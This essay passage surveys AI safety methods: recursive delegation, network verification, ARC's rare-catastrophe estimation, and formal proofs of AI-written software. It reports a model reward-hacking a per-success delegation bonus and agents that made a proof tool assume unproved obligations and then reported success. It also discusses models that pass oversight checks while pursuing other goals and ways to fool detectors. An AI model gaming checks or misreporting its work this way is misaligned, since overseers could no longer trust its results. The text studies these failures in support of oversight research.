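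Training a model to delegate also creates new opportunities for reward hacking. In one experiment, Gandhi and colleagues found that training was stable with a bonus based on the share of delegated tasks that succeeded. When they based the bonus on the number of successes instead, the model learned to launch many copies on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success on the main task eventually collapsed. With a bonus of 0.4 per successful copy, for example, completing ten unnecessary tasks earns 4 points, while solving the main task earns 1.

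Someone or something has to judge whether each subtask succeeded, which is a smaller version of the oversight problem. Gandhi and colleagues used exact checks to judge subtasks in the crafting game and had another model, GPT-5 mini, judge them elsewhere. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, taught the model to do the judging itself. The model writes a list of weighted success criteria before a copy starts work, then scores the copy's result against that list. In a text game that requires coordination, average success rose from 51.9% with Gandhi and colleagues' method to 65.1%, while calls to an outside judge fell from about 148,000 to 36,000.

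But the model needed outside help to become a good judge. With criteria it hadn't learned to write well, success was 51.1%, slightly worse than with the outside judge. The same model does the work and writes the criteria, so rewarding it for high scores could teach it to set easy criteria. The researchers avoided this by training it to rank attempts that an outside check had approved above rejected ones. When they also rewarded criteria for spreading the scores out, whether or not the high scores went to good work, average success in the crafting game dropped from 74.8% to 65.8%. The method reduces the need for outside judgment but still depends on it. For questions that nobody can check, developers would have no reliable approvals to train on.

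Meyerson and colleagues argue that extreme decomposition could make AI safer. Each call gets very little information and a narrow job, which makes it easier to audit, and small models that are less capable of scheming can do most of the work. This is an advantage when people have written the plan. When a model writes the plan, narrow jobs can hide its purpose. Each step of a harmful project may look harmless to a copy given only that step, so someone would have to check the plan as well as the steps.

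### Questions that don't split

Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that many people working briefly on small pieces could match what one person understands after years of study. A mathematician may need to keep a whole problem in mind to see which part matters. The book summaries lost connections between distant chapters for a similar reason.

Christiano and colleagues replied that the helpers can work one after another, so the pieces don't have to be independent. They also argued that splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from their answer, and the next round starts with a more capable X. Nor does X have to reproduce the steps. It may learn to handle the problem as a whole, even though the answers it learned from were built piece by piece.

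The web-search results support the first reply, since delegation helped there even though nearly every step depended on earlier ones. The reply about small gains is weaker, because it holds only if the combined answer is better. X learns whatever the tree produces. If developers had trained GPT-5.1 to match its recursive answers about baggage fees, they would have taught a model with 86% accuracy to give answers that were right 12.5% of the time. Dou and colleagues noticed the drop because they had an answer key. On questions that no person can answer alone, a developer would have to rely on the person at the top to judge whether the partial answers combine into a correct one.

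Developers can partly test that judgment by taking hard questions that experts have already settled, hiding the answers, and checking whether the tree helps. This shows which kinds of question split well, but the unsettled ones may be of a different kind. Meyerson and colleagues also leave open whether some important problems have no usable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

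### Errors that the copies share

Voting removes mistakes that differ between attempts, but not a false belief that a model acquired in training, because every copy has it. Yue and Vance found the same problem with panels of model judges, which tended to reject the same correct answers. HCH has this problem too, since its members are all copies of one person, and an argument that would fool that person once could fool them everywhere in the tree.

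In 2016 Christiano suggested combining several unreliable copies into a more reliable whole, which he called reliability amplification. MAKER shows how well this works when errors are independent. To make errors more independent, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models. Rewording should help when a mistake comes from the prompt's phrasing, but it won't when the model lacks a fact. Different models may have learned the same error from similar data.

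A tree can also include cross-checks. In the 2018 shortest-route puzzle, H tested whether X's suggested next point was connected to the current one, and compared it with an alternative suggestion before choosing. Stable decompositions, which the newer debate rules require, give similar protection by drawing on evidence from several sources. Both can catch an error that affects one part of the tree, but not an error that affects every source or check in the same way.

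### Errors that training introduces

After training, developers keep only X and throw away the tree, the part that people could inspect. X may reach its answers by a completely different route from the tree. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage for solving hard problems, but it makes the answers harder to check.

Small training errors can accumulate from round to round. In the shuffling puzzle, each answer depends on two answers from the level below. Suppose X introduces a new error in 1% of its answers at each of the five levels, which run from two or three shuffles up to 63. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, accuracy at the top is 0.99^31, or 73%. In practice X learned the puzzle well, probably because a network that sees many examples can learn the correct rule despite scattered mistakes. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because the network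 can learn them as part of the rule.

X may also learn a shortcut that works only on the training questions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models given the entire record of a calculation with models given only the current subproblem. Both learned to evaluate expressions similar to those in training, but the models given the entire record did much worse on longer calculations. They could learn, for instance, to copy a number from earlier in the record that had usually matched the answer. The other models weren't given that number, so they had to learn the calculation. Amplification similarly trains X on separate questions, which should rule out shortcuts that depend on the surrounding record. However, the paper's guarantee covers familiar subproblems in new surroundings but not new kinds of subproblem.

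None of this rules out the failure that Hubinger's inner alignment criterion describes, in which X gives the tree's answers during training while pursuing another goal. Developers can rebuild the tree for a random sample of questions and compare its answers with X's. This would reveal frequent differences, but a model that departs from the tree on one question in a million has a 99% chance of passing a check of 10,000 questions. The rebuilt tree also consists of copies of X, so it may give the same wrong answer as X.

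## Checking a neural network on every possible input

Checking every input would catch a one-in-a-million failure that random testing would probably miss. Researchers can do this without running the network on each input, but so far only for small networks or for narrow questions about larger ones.

### From brute force to shorter proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They first used brute force, running each network on all 64^4 (16.8 million) possible inputs. This takes about 2^47 (141 trillion) operations per network and gives its exact accuracy, which was 99.92% on average.

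The researchers then looked for shorter proofs by working out how the networks find the maximum. Each network has a single attention layer, which determines how much weight each number receives. A number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, so the largest usually gets most of the weight, and the network copies it to the output.

Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this type handles the input 12, 50, 7, 30 correctly if it also does so for simpler inputs, in which the maximum (50) and the last number (30) appear with only 12s or only 7s. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, but guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3%. The networks are as accurate as before, but the guarantee is lower because the proof assumes the worst about anything it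 doesn't calculate, such as the exact order of the numbers.

Still shorter proofs examine parts of the network separately and assume the worst for each, even if those worst cases never occur together. The table shows what they save. Its last column applies the growth rates to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors:

| Proof | Operations for the tiny networks | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations for 1,000-token inputs |
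|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | more than 10^5000 |
| At most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | about 10^21 |
| Parts examined separately | 2^21 | 70.2% | about 10^16 |

There are 10^5000 possible inputs of this length. Chips would have to improve at the current rate for about 29,000 years before checking every input became practical. Understanding the network reduces the number of operations from exponential to polynomial. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second could finish the 10^21 operations then needed in 12 days.

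But the shorter proofs depend on the network having one attention layer and a very simple task. The main obstacle to extending them is bounding how small errors combine. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices, and a short proof replaces each matrix with a simpler approximation. In the real network, the resulting errors mostly don't add up, but a proof must allow for the worst possible combination unless someone can explain why it doesn't happen. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

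More layers would probably make this worse. If the worst-case error doubled at each layer, it would grow a millionfold over twenty layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation for why the errors stay small. If they are right, some networks would have no compact proof of this kind, though better models could help find whatever structure exists.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related approach to much larger networks, including GPT-2 (124 million parameters), but covers only tiny changes to one input at a time. The method also relies on a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 2, random tests and deliberate attacks found no violations of the bounds in 450 cases. This is good evidence that the bounds hold, but the tests could have missed a violation, so the result isn't a strict proof. Raising the factor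 from 1.5 to 2 also lowered the share of cases the method could certify at one setting from 54% to 40%.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Most research on verifying networks is about whether a network gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each may rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, there are about 10^1466 nearby images. Verifiers handle them all at once with bound propagation, which calculates a range that the network's output can't leave.

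*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be anything from −1 to 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer computes z = y₁ + y₂. Adding the two ranges puts z between −4 and 4, but z equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2, so the calculated range is twice as wide as it should be. Adding the ranges allows for y₁ and y₂ both being 2 at the same time, but y₁ is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and y₂ is then 0.

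A more precise method, CROWN, expresses each bound as a formula in the original inputs. In this example, x₂ cancels out and the range is exact.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps, which such formulas can only approximate. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the output is ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) and we want to prove that it never exceeds 2.5. Its real maximum is 2, but simple ranges give an upper bound of 4. CROWN replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For y between −2 and 2, that line is (y + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives an upper bound of x₁ + 2, which can reach 3, still too high to prove the 2.5 limit.

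Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and calculates new bounds for each:

- If y₁ is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 2.
- If neither is negative, the output is 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only y₂ is negative, the output is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

These cases cover every input, which proves the property. There are four combinations of signs, but the first case settled two of them at once. Each ReLU whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so fifty such ReLUs could require about 10^15 cases. A verifier is fast when good bounds settle large groups of cases early.

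A sound verifier never reports a proof of a false property. Simple ranges and CROWN are sound but incomplete, so they may return "unknown" even if the property is true. A complete verifier, such as one that adds branch-and-bound, eventually finds either a proof or a counterexample (an input that violates the property), but this may take far longer than anyone can wait.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

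The best comparison of verifiers is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tuned versions of CROWN with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by proving the property or finding a counterexample, using one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The time limits for the whole track add up to 132 hours.

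| Networks | Parameters | Problems α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, whose inputs can be positive or negative in up to 10^90 combinations. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, some checks took days and some never finished. In 2026 three tools completed every check within a 116-second limit. Part of this progress came from better bounds, and part from graphics processors, which can calculate bounds for thousands of cases at once.

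The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers in the competition, but α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG-16 problems, which ranged from changes to one pixel to changes across the whole image. This is probably because small changes leave the signs of most neurons fixed. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear step, which are harder to bound. Those in the competition had only two or three layers. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had already removed the ones that simple methods could solve.

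Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence that ACT is better, because the α,β-CROWN team had also removed most problems with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported proofs would rarely lose points there. Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, returned at least one result that the organizers counted as incorrect, though some were counterexamples in an invalid format. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

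Better AI models have already helped build verifiers. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write the verifier Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems and came second, close behind a tool that draws on years of research.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier for ordinary small photos that was right on 83.5% of test images and provably stable on 66.0% when each color value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network with the same design that had to withstand changes of up to 8 steps was right on 57.2% and provably stable on 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems from six such networks.

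Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of reducing memory use by splitting verification between two processors. Dividing all the calculations halved peak memory, but the bounds became much looser in deeper networks because parts of the calculation fell back on simple ranges. Storing the weights in pieces and assembling one layer at a time gave exactly the same bounds as one processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. During branch-and-bound, however, most of the memory went to settings that the verifier tunes for each neuron. More hardware can therefore make room for larger networks, but the number of cases still doubles with each uncertain ReLU.

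The sentence classifiers show how far these results are from verifying a language model. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The verifier checks a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. The winner proved 418 boxes safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. Neither the proofs nor the counterexamples cover the language model that produced the numbers, and some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. Proving that a model never deceives its users would also require an exact specification of deception.

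### Why the worst cases are hard

The 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that the problem is in NP, because anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore be used to quickly solve every other problem in NP, including scheduling problems and large sudokus.

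The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find values for the variables that meet all of them. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. A neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if that condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such neuron for each condition and adds up their outputs, so the total is 0 exactly when the formula is true. A few more neurons rule out values between 0 and 1. Proving that the total never reaches 0 therefore proves that the formula has no solution.

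VNN-COMP uses networks of this kind to test verifiers because the organizers know the answers in advance. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all 100, with formulas of up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size. The networks people want to verify may be much easier, but developers can't count on that for a new network.

Many computer scientists went further and assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the hardest 3-SAT problems take time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 AI systems proved it false. OpenAI released a refutation verified by the proof-checking program Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm came from an internal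 Claude model. In the title, 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables.

This removes an argument that verification is hopeless. The translation above needs only a few neurons for each variable and condition, so if the hypothesis had been true, every complete verifier would have needed time roughly exponential in the number of neurons on the hardest networks. That conclusion has lost its support, as have many other results that assumed the hypothesis. Researchers still don't know whether P equals NP, so they don't know whether a polynomial-time verifier is possible either.

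The refutation doesn't provide a practical verifier either. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps on a formula with n variables would count as 2^o(n), but it would still need about 10^30 steps for 10,000 variables. Using it to check a network also requires a translation in the opposite direction, from the network to a formula, and the formula may be much larger than the network. If a network with n neurons became a formula with n² variables, the algorithm would take 2^n steps and lose its advantage.

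### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested getting around compounding errors by estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund their work, is developing such estimates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains how they might be used in training. Developers would build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, search for the kinds of input most likely to cause catastrophes, and train the model to avoid causing them. This requires estimating how often catastrophes occur, and random sampling is of little use for that if catastrophes are extremely rare.

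Knowing the structure of the model and the detector could make it easier to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling whole outputs would take about 10^18 samples, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

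ARC hopes to find an algorithm that can do this for any network, using an explanation of the network's structure. The explanation could be as long as the network itself and unreadable to people, since only the algorithm has to use it. ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that an explanation always exists with which the algorithm can do at least as well as random sampling. If M is the network's output, E[M] its true average and G the estimate, the squared error should satisfy

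(G − E[M])² ≤ ε² Var(M)

on average over a range of questions about the network, in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. For a yes-or-no output and a budget of 10,000 runs, this allows a typical error of at most half a percentage point. Matching sampling would not be enough to detect a probability of 10^−18. ARC expects an algorithm that never does worse than sampling to do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

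The results so far concern much simpler cases. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found an algorithm that competes with sampling for networks with random weights. It starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs, then calculates each layer's from those of the layer before. The available compute determines how many correlations it can track. With 1,000 neurons per layer and enough compute to run the network ten million times, it could track the million or so correlations between pairs of neurons, but not the billion between triples. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarizes a later paper, which shows that for wide networks this approach is more accurate than sampling in theory and in practice, without running the network.

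Random networks are only a starting point, because they haven't learned anything, and the dangerous behavior that developers worry about would be learned. ARC had worked on more complex models earlier. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that examined a model's internals beat simple sampling, and the team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory. The method for random networks doesn't carry over directly to trained ones, because training can make correlations among many neurons as important as those between pairs. In 2025 ARC had a partial solution for two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer is trained. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the research program an ambitious bet.

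Even if the principle is true, someone has to find the explanation for each network. ARC proposes to build it during training, as the network's structure develops, and expects this to take no more computation than the training itself. That would at most double the total computation, a delay of up to about five months by the earlier formula.

The estimates would also offer less assurance than a proof. They are accurate on average over the randomness in training, so a particular network could still be an exception. They also depend on a detector that a capable model might fool. Anyone can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) algorithm would accept the explanation without verifying it. ARC researchers considered a stricter version that wouldn't need this trust. It would take longer by a factor equal to the network's size, or about a billion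 for a network with a billion parameters, and they don't expect that to be feasible.

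## Proving AI-written software and plans correct

Developers can also avoid having to trust the network. They ask it for a program or plan, along with a proof that the program or plan meets a specification, and use it only if a small, trusted program called a proof checker accepts the proof. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works, so developers don't have to prove anything about its weights, and the network can be too large to verify and too complicated to understand.

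### Why checking stays cheap

Suppose a model writes a program that should return the larger of two 64-bit numbers, a and b. Testing every pair would take about 3 × 10^38 runs, but a proof needs only two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the program correctly returns a. Otherwise, it correctly returns b. The checker confirms that the cases cover every pair and that each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule.

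Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. If ten moves look plausible at each step, there are 10^50 possible arguments of 50 steps, and the prover has to find one that works. The checker reads only the 50 steps it receives, so its work grows with the length of the proof and doesn't get harder when the prover is more capable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker.

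A proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, however convincing the rest is, whereas a debate judge may believe an invented quotation. If a model hallucinates, it has to try again, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*. The main remaining danger is a bug in the checker that a capable model could exploit. The developers of Lean, a programming language and proof system, therefore host several independently written checkers. A false proof would go unnoticed only if it triggered a bug in every one of them.

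### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

Proving software correct is an old idea, but it used to take an enormous amount of work. A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) that had 8,700 lines of C code as of 2009. Kleppmann reports that proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of code.

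Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that formally verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write the proofs this requires, and for most software the bugs cost less than the proof would. Faster chips wouldn't have helped much, because expert labor was the scarce resource.

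### Software that AI agents wrote and verified

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project at the author's employer, the German security company secunet. AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada suited to verification. An agent started from a technical standard, wrote tests, stated what each part of the program should do, and wrote the code. A tool called GNATprove then broke the claim of correctness into small statements, called proof obligations, which automatic solvers tried to prove. If a proof failed, the agent received an error message and revised its work. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

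The tool proved all 49,280 obligations, although 5,039 concerned a component that people wrote. The proofs show that the code computes the right function for AES encryption and some other standard methods. For the communication protocols and the newer schemes meant to resist quantum computers, they show only that the code is free of errors such as reading outside its memory.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than comparable verification by hand, but this rests on one comparison, which Philipp calls "illustrative only". A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a version of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, while the agents needed six hours of supervision. Counting review and the time spent building the agents' instructions lowers the ratio from 40 to about 20.

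Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a much larger saving, though the company is describing its own product. With some human help, its agents translated all 1,276 statements in a logic textbook from the proof language Rocq into Lean, and proved each translation equivalent to the original. A program generated the theorem to prove for each statement, so nobody had to write 1,276 specifications. The agents completed 1,237 statements alone. Six were too hard for them, and people solved those in about 15 hours. The agents then finished the other 33, which depended on those six.

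The company estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, over 350 times as long. No human team did the job for comparison, and the 15 hours don't include building the program that generates the theorems. The statements also come from a textbook rather than working software.

The agents succeeded only because they could treat earlier, verified translations as finished parts. No agent succeeded when it had to handle more than nine connected statements at once. Reusing verified parts is a form of decomposition in which the checker rejects a faulty part before anything else relies on it, whereas in the question trees discussed earlier, a wrong answer could pass unnoticed to the level above.

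The models wrote about 8.5 million lines to produce a final 25,000 lines of translation and 215,000 lines of proof. Verification still has a large overhead, but most of it is now computation, which keeps getting cheaper.

AI seems to save less time when a proof needs new ideas. In a talk about their own system, Lean's developers describe how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. (A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse memory.) With Claude handling the routine parts, he needed 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months, but he still had to supply the new proof strategies himself.

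| Work | Human effort by hand | Human effort with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM encryption | 6 weeks | 6 hours | 20–40 |
| Textbook translation | 2.75 person-years (estimated) | 15 hours | over 350 |
| Move borrow checker | 5–6 months (estimated) | 27 working days | 4–5 |

GitHub has tried to automate even the choice of what to prove. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that the company's tool produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human work. That count doesn't show how much of the software the theorems cover, but the tool also found real bugs in a drone autopilot, so at least some of its work was useful.

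The most striking evidence of what AI provers can do comes from mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI settled a long-standing question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and published a Lean proof alongside the 166-page paper. According to Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, the formal verification took 17 hours. Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. He starts from an old rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and multiplies it by 20 because research papers are denser. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours don't account for how much computation ran in parallel. Even so, a formal proof of this size would hardly have been feasible by hand.

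A mathematician can usually state a theorem in a few lines and check the formal version against its intended meaning. Software rarely comes with such a short and complete statement of what it should do.

### Correct proofs of the wrong property

Suppose a program is meant to return the larger of two 64-bit numbers, but its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as both inputs. A program that always returns the largest possible 64-bit number would meet this specification, and a proof that it does so would be valid even though the program is useless. To prevent this, someone has to notice that the specification must also require the result to equal one of the inputs.

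Engineers distinguish verification from validation, which means checking whether the specification and the system meet people's needs (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *The Singapore Consensus*). Making proofs easier to produce mainly helps with verification.

Philipp's project shows how easily code can pass its proofs and still be wrong. In a program for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof obligation passed, and the two computers even completed their opening exchange. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In FrodoKEM, standard test cases revealed that an agent had written an encoding step that was right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones.

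The agents also cheated. When one couldn't prove some obligations, it inserted a command telling the tool to assume they were true, then reported success. After the instructions forbade this, agents marked parts of the code as exempt from proof instead. Some exemptions are legitimate, so a ban wouldn't work and a person had to review them. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) argues that a trusted checker is much harder to reward-hack than a set of tests. That is plausible for the checker itself, but developers also have to prevent agents from changing what has to be proved.

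A dishonest model would have more ways to do harm. It could choose any program that meets the specification, including one that reveals a secret through the time it takes to run. Philipp tested for timing leaks because the proofs didn't cover them. The proofs also assume that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

Developers can reduce the problem by taking the specification from something that already exists. Theorem Labs did this by requiring each translation to match its source. It had to require that the statements match part by part, because under the simplest definition of equivalence all true statements are equivalent, so "1 = 1" would be an acceptable translation of "this compiler is correct". Using an existing specification works for translating or speeding up old software, but not for a new task that has no original to match.

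### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of proof to AI systems that act in the world, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, and a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification, or that its probability of violating the specification is below some limit. The approach also allows weaker guarantees, such as an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation.

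Two of their examples show how much the difficulty varies:

| Part | Translating a program | Medical diagnosis | How much cheaper proof helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do | The human body and its environment | Little |
| Specification | Same behavior as the original, without certain security flaws | Accurate diagnosis and effective treatment | Somewhat |
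| Verifier | Proves that the translation meets the specification | Limits the probability of bad advice | A great deal |

AI provers reduce the work of verification. They can also help people improve a specification, for example by finding cases where two versions of it conflict, but no proof can supply missing facts about the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that avoid this difficulty, such as building DNA synthesizers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. The specification could then be a list of forbidden sequences, and the verifier wouldn't need to predict how a disease spreads.

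### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of this approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that ARIA, a British government research agency, began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that AI could manage systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build support for releasing powerful AI only through a gatekeeper that blocks any output without suitable guarantees.

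ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In late 2025 it dropped its search for a team to train specialized models, because Dalrymple expected general models to gain most of the needed abilities anyway. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, writes that the £18 million for training specialized models went to open-source tools for specifications and proofs. ARIA then canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

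Better models removed one obstacle faster than ARIA expected, but they also undermined part of its plan to get the method adopted. ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent. Cybersecurity is also one of the easier places to start, since a world model for software requires far less knowledge of people and nature than one for an energy grid. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its existing projects on physical systems continue.

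### When the world model is wrong

A proof about a plan is only as good as the predictions it relies on. Suppose that a plan has n steps, and that the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier has proved the plan safe according to the model, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that it is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If each step of a 1,000-step plan has a one-in-a-thousand probability of error, even a perfect proof guarantees only a 37% chance that the plan is safe. Guaranteeing 99.9% requires an error probability of about one in a million per step.

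It is also hard to know ε. A model may predict ordinary events well but be wrong about the unusual plans an AI system proposes. A planner that searches many options for one that passes the verifier may even select plans for which the model is too optimistic, much as a policy finds answers that its judge wrongly accepts. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe to use.

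Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can allow for a range of possible human behavior, and the verifier can approve only plans that are safe across that range. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy but the system less useful. A self-driving car that had to be safe whatever other drivers did might never be allowed onto the road.

Their second reply is that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate enough models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could inspect them. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behavior could be both highly accurate and understandable.

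They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over ordinary testing, because people can dispute a written assumption and monitor whether it holds. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models whose errors they can measure and correct as they go. This approach would help most where mistakes are visible and reversible.

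### Harm and deception

Some of the most important properties are hard even to state. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, we would need a definition of harm and a way to predict what each user will do with the advice. If we instead required that it never give advice it believes to be harmful, the verifier would need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs. The verifier would also need this to prove that the chatbot never lies.

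Replacing "harm" with something measurable, such as hospital admissions, allows reward hacking, because a system could meet the target by discouraging people from going to hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a logical specification could use neural networks to recognize concepts that people can't define. But a proof would then show only that the plan meets the specification according to those networks, which may make errors like those of the model judges described earlier.

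Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A specification can also err on the side of caution by forbidding whole classes of action, even if some of them are harmless. And a specification can be fully satisfied, unlike a reward that can always go higher, so the system has less reason to push a flawed definition to extremes. It still has some reason to do so if it is also looking for the most profitable plan that the specification permits.

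Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalize what people want. That is fair, but it doesn't make deception easier to define. For general-purpose assistants, this looks like a conceptual limit that better provers won't remove until someone finds a usable definition.

### What impossibility theorems exclude

Another objection is that mathematics rules out a perfect gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run. The only rule is that the program must never open a certain safe. Suppose a program checks each even number from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved.

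The same trick works with any calculation, since a program can run the calculation and open the safe when it finishes. A gatekeeper that certified every safe program and no unsafe ones could therefore confirm, for every calculation that runs forever, that it does so. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules this out, so any gatekeeper that certifies every safe program must also certify at least one unsafe program.

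With a time limit, the gatekeeper can run a program for the whole permitted time and see what happens, but Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is always right can be much faster on every program. A program can get the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite, so any early verdict on that program is wrong.

Such programs are rare unless someone writes them deliberately, as a misaligned model might. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and watching each for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones that Pérez-Acle could identify.

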